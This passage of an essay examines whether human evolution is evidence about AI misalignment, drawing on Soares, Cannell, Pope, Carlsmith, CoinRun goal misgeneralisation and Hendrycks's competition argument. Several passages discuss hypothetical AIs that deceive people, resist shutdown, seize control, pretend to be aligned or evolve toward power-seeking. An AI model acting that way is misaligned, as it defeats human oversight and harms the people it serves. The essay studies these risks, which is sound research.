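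Soares grants that people care a great deal about children. But if your children could move to silicon and leave their genomes behind, you would probably go on loving them. He therefore thinks the link between loving children and spreading genes will weaken as technology gives people more ways to have one without the other. He calls it uncontroversial that humans do not maximise fitness. His more contested claim is that a future run by an AI would go badly if the AI valued human good only as much as humans value fitness.

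These offers are impossible, and people are poor judges of what they would do in impossible situations. Sperm donation offers a real example. In 2023 a Dutch court ordered a man to stop donating after he had fathered at least 550 children. A child receives half of each parent's genome, so he had passed on the equivalent of at least 275 copies of his own, while a father of two passes on one. Not every man could do this, because clinics limit donations and demand is finite. But very few try, and most who know it is possible do not feel they are missing anything.

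Sotala doubts that modern behaviour is much of a break from the past. People limited their families long before the pill, including by neglecting or killing newborns, as some foraging societies have done. Foragers tend to have small families because children are a burden to them, and farmers have larger ones because children can work. He thinks selection gave people many desires and a way of weighing them, and that this still works as it always has. He cites a 2022 survey in which 22 per cent of adults neither had children nor wanted any, while the other 78 per cent had children or wanted them.

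Infanticide is a poor substitute for contraception, though. A woman who kills or abandons a newborn has already been through a long and dangerous pregnancy. Contraception spares her that, which makes it far easier to choose other things over children. Sotala is probably right that people want much the same things as their ancestors did, and the argument's defenders agree. They claim that the same desires now produce different results, and that people who cared only about fitness would have changed their behavior when the results changed.

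### Counting humans as a success

Jacob Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* reaches the opposite conclusion from Soares by measuring evolution's success as something like the number of copies of the genes that define humans. By that measure humans are enormously successful. There were probably a few million people before farming began, and there are now more than eight billion, while only a few hundred thousand chimpanzees survive in the wild. Cannell disputes the prediction that a failure of inner alignment would leave humanity with nothing, because he thinks human evolution produced a great deal of what evolution selects for.

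Humans look less successful at passing on their genes when judged by birth rates. At an average of 1.5 children per couple, each parent passes on 0.75 of a genome's worth of copies, compared with 1.0 at two children per couple. In practice, replacement takes about 2.1 children, because some die before having children and slightly more boys than girls are born. After ten generations at 0.75, a population would shrink to about 6 per cent of its original size. In the 2024 revision of its *World Population Prospects*, the United Nations put the world average at about 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.3 in 1990, with more than half of all countries below 2.1. The UN still projected that the population would grow until the 2080s, to about 10.3 billion, largely because so many people are now young.

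The verdict therefore depends on what one counts:

| Yardstick | Figures | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Copies per parent, at 1.5 children per couple | 0.75, against 1.0 at replacement | Shrinking |
| Share of the next generation, if every couple has 1.5 | The same as before | No change |
| Share of the next generation, if other couples average 2.25 | Two thirds of the average | Losing ground |
| Number of humans | From a few million to over eight billion | Huge success |
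| Copies per father, against the Dutch donor | 1 for a father of two, against 275 | Far short of what is possible |

Share of descendants is the closest of these measures to what selection acts on. *Thoughts on Evo-Bio Math and Mesa-Optimization* distinguishes having many descendants from having a large share of the species's descendants, and argues that selection in sexual species acts on the share. Multiplying everyone's descendants equally leaves the shares unchanged. Most of Cannell's total therefore doesn't count, for the same reason that DNA common to all humans doesn't count toward relatedness in Hamilton's rule. Farming and medicine multiplied the copies of rival alleles together, and that growth alone did not favour one over another.

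Cannell could answer that shares are the wrong measure of how much of its goal an optimiser achieves. Someone who wanted there to be many human genomes would be delighted with the present. This is a reasonable objection to treating evolution as a total failure. Population growth is weaker evidence about what people want, because most of it came while they had few good ways to avoid having children. In a footnote, Cannell also warns against any definition of peak fitness that does not put humans at the top, which chooses the measure to fit the conclusion. Selection also has no population size at which its goal is met, so if eight billion is a success because it is more than a million, then a million was already a success because it was more than a thousand.

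Katja Grace, another AI researcher, defines evolution's target even more broadly. In *have we really forsaken natural selection* she takes up the usual charge that people who cared about spreading their genes would spend today's wealth on raising families of fifty, not on pampered dogs and smart sitting rooms. She answers that natural selection, in the broadest sense, favours whatever tends to go on existing, and that people care a good deal about staying alive and about the survival of their families, their cultures and humanity. She describes human motives well, but almost anything that lasts would hit so broad a target. That humans hit it is therefore weak evidence that an optimiser passed on its goal.

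Cannell's case also depends on there being many humans. Some want large families and others want no children, but the species has still grown. He accepts that the comparison would fail if a single AI suddenly took over the world, because the outcome would then depend on that system's goals. He likens this to one medieval person gaining the same power by magic. The result would depend on who it was, since some medieval people would have filled the world with their descendants and others had taken vows of chastity.

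## Whether training an AI resembles natural selection

Any conclusion about humans is a guide to AI only if training an AI works enough like natural selection. Both processes keep whatever has done well so far, but they differ in most other respects, and people disagree about which differences matter.

### How training works

A neural network is a long calculation that depends on numbers called weights, and a large language model has billions of them. They start out random, so the first outputs are nonsense. Engineers feed in a batch of examples, such as passages of text in which the network has to guess each next word. A program then computes the loss, a single number that is higher the worse the guesses were. It works backwards through the calculation to find out, for every weight, how much a slight increase would raise or lower the loss. Then it moves each weight a little in the direction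 that lowers the loss, and goes on to the next batch. For one weight, *w*, the step is

new *w* = *w* − *η* × ∂*L*/∂*w*

where ∂*L*/∂*w* is how steeply the loss *L* rises as *w* increases, and *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step. If the slope is 2 and *η* is 0.001, the weight drops by 0.002. This is called gradient descent. Once a network can predict text, developers usually put it through further rounds in which it writes answers, people or other AI models score them, and similar adjustments make high-scoring answers more likely.

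Natural selection doesn't trace a success or failure back to the genes responsible, because an animal lives or dies with its whole genome. If two alleles start out equally common and one leaves 1 per cent more copies than the other, the more successful allele goes from 50 to about 50.25 per cent in one generation.

Gradient descent also changes the trained network directly, whereas selection changes genomes, which build brains that then do their own learning. In that respect, gradient descent is closer to the learning one person's brain does between birth and death, so the table also includes a human lifetime.

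| | Natural selection | A human lifetime | Training a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The genome, which builds a learning brain | Connections in the brain | The network's weights |
| What drives the changes | Who leaves more descendants | Inborn rewards and errors of prediction | A score that engineers choose |
| How often feedback comes | Once a generation | Continually | After every batch |
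| Whether learning survives to the next round | No, except through culture | Yes, until death | Yes, and engineers can copy it |
| Whether a designer can look and correct | No | Parents and teachers can, from outside | Yes, though much of the inside is hard to read |
| Whether the learner could represent the target | Not genetic fitness | Often, if the target is something parents teach | Often, in a language model |

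### Is a lifetime the better comparison?

The AI researcher Quintin Pope has made the fullest case for the middle column. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) won first prize in an essay contest held by the funder Open Philanthropy. It starts from the fact that nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies. Assuming that a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, Pope calculates that one brain makes about 1.2 billion updates for each step of selection.

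Humans used culture to keep some of what each generation learned from being lost. Pope estimates that even if only one ten-thousandth of it reaches the next generation, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. He thinks this explains why human abilities grew so suddenly, and that AI developers have no similar gain available. They already put most of their computing power into training one large network, and they don't delete what it has learned after each step.

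Pope also regards ancestral and modern humans as two separate training runs with different data. A modern child has roughly the same genes as its ancestors, but its brain is new and learns in the modern city from the start. In the evolution argument, life on the savannah is training and life in a modern city is the test, so contraception and ice cream are examples of how one trained system behaves in new surroundings. On Pope's account, they are examples of how two training runs differ, and Pope expects two runs to differ more than one trained system does when its surroundings change.

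In another post, *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, he explains people's liking for ice cream as ordinary learning from built-in rewards, much as Dawkins explained the taste for sugar. He advises engineers not to reward an AI for bad actions. He admits that this is hard, because the rewards often come from another trained network, and nobody knows exactly what that network rewards.

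Pope accepts more of the evolution argument than his titles suggest. In the same post, he writes that training on an objective almost never produces a system that aims at that objective. Language models are trained to predict text, but when told in a prompt that they can influence their future training data, they don't simply choose the most predictable texts. Human brains constantly predict what the eyes will see next, yet people don't sit in dark rooms to make prediction easier. Pope denies that this mismatch between objective and behavior is alarming in itself, or that we can learn from human evolution how badly an AI will behave.

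Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, objects that if civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years, and humans had consciously pursued genetic fitness, everyone would have found that reassuring about AI. He concludes that what actually happened must be at least weak evidence for concern.

This is correct, but "a little" may be very little. In an invented example, someone gives even odds to two views, that training usually passes on its goal and that it usually doesn't. They think creatures like our ancestors would end up devoted to fitness 5 per cent of the time if the first view is true and 1 per cent if the second is. Finding that humans were devoted to fitness would raise the probability of the first view from 50 to 83 per cent, but finding that they aren't lowers it only to 49 per cent. If Pope is right that our ancestors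 had almost no chance of aiming at fitness, we should expect their failure to do so on either view.

Mowshowitz has a better point about the separate training runs. If what people want depends heavily on the data their brains receive, then an AI's values will depend on the details of its training, which developers keep changing as they build more capable systems. He doesn't see why this should reassure anyone. Pope would answer that developers choose the data, and that training a model to act in a certain way mainly makes it more likely to act that way in similar circumstances. Comparing human behavior on the savannah and in modern cities can't settle how similar the circumstances must be.

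Pope and Mowshowitz also disagree about how fast AI could improve. Pope allows that it could still improve very quickly by doing AI research or gathering its own training data, though he expects a smaller jump than culture gave humans. Mowshowitz thinks both routes closely resemble culture, in which people work out how to teach others and prepare the material to do it.

Pope says in a footnote that even the lifetime comparison may not be very informative, only more so than the comparison with evolution. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who has worked with him, expects more from it. Turner proposed in 2022 that researchers study how people come to hold values, since every person acquires them through learning. Many people, for instance, care about their dogs and not just the pleasant feelings dogs give them. If researchers understood how this happens, they might see how to train an AI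 to care about something beyond its score. Some of his colleagues replied that the mechanisms they could think of were unlikely to keep working in much more capable minds. Turner thought researchers tended to dismiss humans as a jumble of evolutionary hacks without looking closely.

Even if training an AI is more like a person's lifetime than like natural selection, the resulting goals can still differ from the rewards used in training. A brain that starts with Dawkins's list of rewards can grow into a person who would refuse a drug that gave constant pleasure. Dog owners may be glad that their affection no longer depends on the reward that helped to form it, but an engineer who wanted a system to pursue exactly that reward would not have got the intended result.

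### Fitness, kindness and grandchildren

The difference in the last row of the table weakens the comparison most. As Yudkowsky noted, our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness to aim at. Pope compares evolution to someone who shapes a plane's fuselage at take-off, without knowing where the airport is, and hopes the plane lands there. A language model, by contrast, has processed a great deal of writing about kindness before anyone trains it to be kind.

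The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, argues similarly that AIs need to understand concepts such as honesty and helpfulness very early, which makes their motives more likely to form around those concepts. A commenter on *Sharp Left Turn discourse* adds that developers can also train a model on a written specification of how it should behave. Evolution, by contrast, gave humans only some basic desires, such as for food and comfort.

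One reply is that our ancestors did have a concept that would have served nearly as well, that of having many grandchildren. A person who cared about that above all else would have spread their genes very effectively. Selection nevertheless produced lust, hunger and affection for children. Many people do want grandchildren, but it is rarely their overriding goal. So a concept can be available and close to the target without becoming the goal.

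How much this matters for AI depends on why it happened. One possible reason is that every child has to learn the concept of a grandchild, and each brain may store it in a different pattern of connections. Genes would then have no fixed place to attach a reward to the concept. Gradient descent doesn't have this problem, because it adjusts the network that holds the concept.

Evolution may also have produced hunger rather than a desire for grandchildren because hunger has useful effects within hours, while a desire for grandchildren takes decades of planning to have any. That would be more worrying, since a network might also get a good score more easily through a few habits than through a general concern for people. Carlsmith himself cautions that an AI can know what honesty means without being motivated by it. AIs learn human concepts early, which removes one reason to expect training to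 fail as evolution did but does not show that it will succeed.

*The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about AI risk, gives the optimist's side to a character named Simplicia. She complains that her opponent insists, as a matter of ideology, that training can't shape a system's goals, even though engineers routinely train networks for very specific tasks and get what they trained for. That fairly describes much of machine learning, but a system can also do well in training while pursuing a goal other than the intended one, like the AI in the maze with red doors.

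### Evidence from trained systems

In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues published a real case of this in the video game CoinRun. The player's character runs from left to right past pits and monsters, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers then moved it to random places, their agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. They called this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that a system keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Placing the coin at random in as few as 2 per cent of the training levels made the failure noticeably less common.

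CoinRun supports the argument's conclusion without relying on human evolution. It involves one trained network in a changed environment, the kind of case that Pope says human history doesn't provide. It also shows the limits of his advice about rewards. The researchers rewarded the agent for reaching a coin, never for ignoring one, but running to the right earned the same score.

The remedy, however, counts against the comparison with selection, because the researchers could see what had gone wrong and change the training levels, whereas nobody could add ice cream to the environment of the Pleistocene. Changing the levels works only if somebody notices which two things have been occurring together in them. The agent also had no concept of a coin before training, so its mistake is weak evidence about language models, which start their later training with many human concepts.

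*Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026) reports more recent evidence from such models. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops Claude, trained an older version of Claude to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. The model's own misbehaviour on a test that used fictional dilemmas then fell to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from resisting temptation. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should act and why. When the researchers instead trained a model directly on cases resembling the test, its test score improved, but separate audits of its behaviour showed no improvement.

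The success with advice weakens the strong conclusion that misalignment will happen by default and be disastrous. It also weakens premise 3, because natural selection cannot give an organism reasons. The failure in the audits looks more like CoinRun. If all the training cases are of one kind, a model that behaves well only in cases of that kind earns the same score as one that behaves well in general, and training apparently produced something closer to the former.

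In December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote about the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what goes on inside models. He reported that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This supports the weak conclusion that misalignment can happen, but it offers less support for the idea of a mesa-optimiser with a goal of its own. A model that behaves well in some settings and badly in others may have no consistent goal, whereas the CoinRun agent repeatedly headed for the end of the level.

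These results strengthen a doubt that the researcher Ben Garfinkel has raised. People who work with learning systems already know that these systems can behave in unintended ways in unfamiliar situations, and Garfinkel questions whether the example of human evolution adds much to that knowledge. The human example once had the advantage of involving a far more capable learner than any agent in a simple video game, but researchers can now test capable language models directly and vary their training to see what changes their behavior.

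### Would strange goals be disastrous?

Carlsmith's essay is largely a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that present methods will produce AIs with a tangle of strange drives, and that a superintelligent AI with such drives would take over and create a world that humans would consider almost worthless. Carlsmith finds it quite plausible that AIs will have strange drives. He is also willing to accept that an AI with slightly wrong long-term goals, and the power to pursue them as hard as possible, would leave little that humans value.

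Carlsmith replies that developers need AIs that follow instructions safely, not an AI that anyone would trust with that much power. This depends mostly on whether an AI turns down opportunities to deceive people, resist being shut down or seize control. It could turn them down for reasons that no human would have. He compares this to image-classifying software, which can be reliable enough for practical use even though people can design pictures that fool it but would not fool a person.

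Carlsmith also accuses pessimists of counting only the evidence that suits them. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, alarmed people with its erratic behaviour. He argues that anyone who treats Sydney as evidence that alignment is hard should treat the scarcity of similar cases since as evidence that it is easier than they thought.

If Carlsmith is right, a mismatch between an AI's goals and its training objective would lead to disaster only if the AI also failed in situations where failure would be catastrophic. Lindsey's observation about narrow contexts is more troubling here than strange goals are. An AI is unlikely to meet many real chances to escape human control during training, so it has to learn to refuse them from situations that are different. Carlsmith accepts that strange motives would make its behaviour harder to predict when such a chance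 arises, and that his reply doesn't cover AIs that only pretend to be aligned. He calls relying on the refusals of smarter-than-human AIs with strange drives "extremely dangerous", and wants any period of doing so to be short.

### Competition between AIs

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, made a different argument from natural selection in 2023, one that doesn't depend on how training works. He argued that AI systems are themselves beginning to evolve, because they vary, later models inherit features from earlier ones, and the most successful survive in the market. Since natural selection tends to produce selfishness, he expects competition between companies and between armed forces to favour AIs that are deceptive and seek power. Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, agrees that AI meets the minimal conditions for natural selection, but replies that only blind selection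 tends to produce selfishness. Breeders made most dogs gentle by deciding which ones could reproduce, and people still decide which AIs to build and release. His post draws on an article of the same name, written with the philosopher Simon Friederich for *Philosophical Studies*, which treats blindness as a matter of degree: the more intelligent planning directs the process, the less Darwinian it is. Hendrycks expects competition to erode human control, because companies and governments that hand more decisions to AIs will beat those that don't. Boudry points to aviation, a competitive industry that became much safer because passengers wanted safety. But passengers hear about plane crashes, while the buyer of a deceptive AI may not find out that it is deceptive. Boudry does agree with Hendrycks that if people ever let superintelligent AIs compete to survive and reproduce without human control,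 the AIs might well evolve a desire to dominate.
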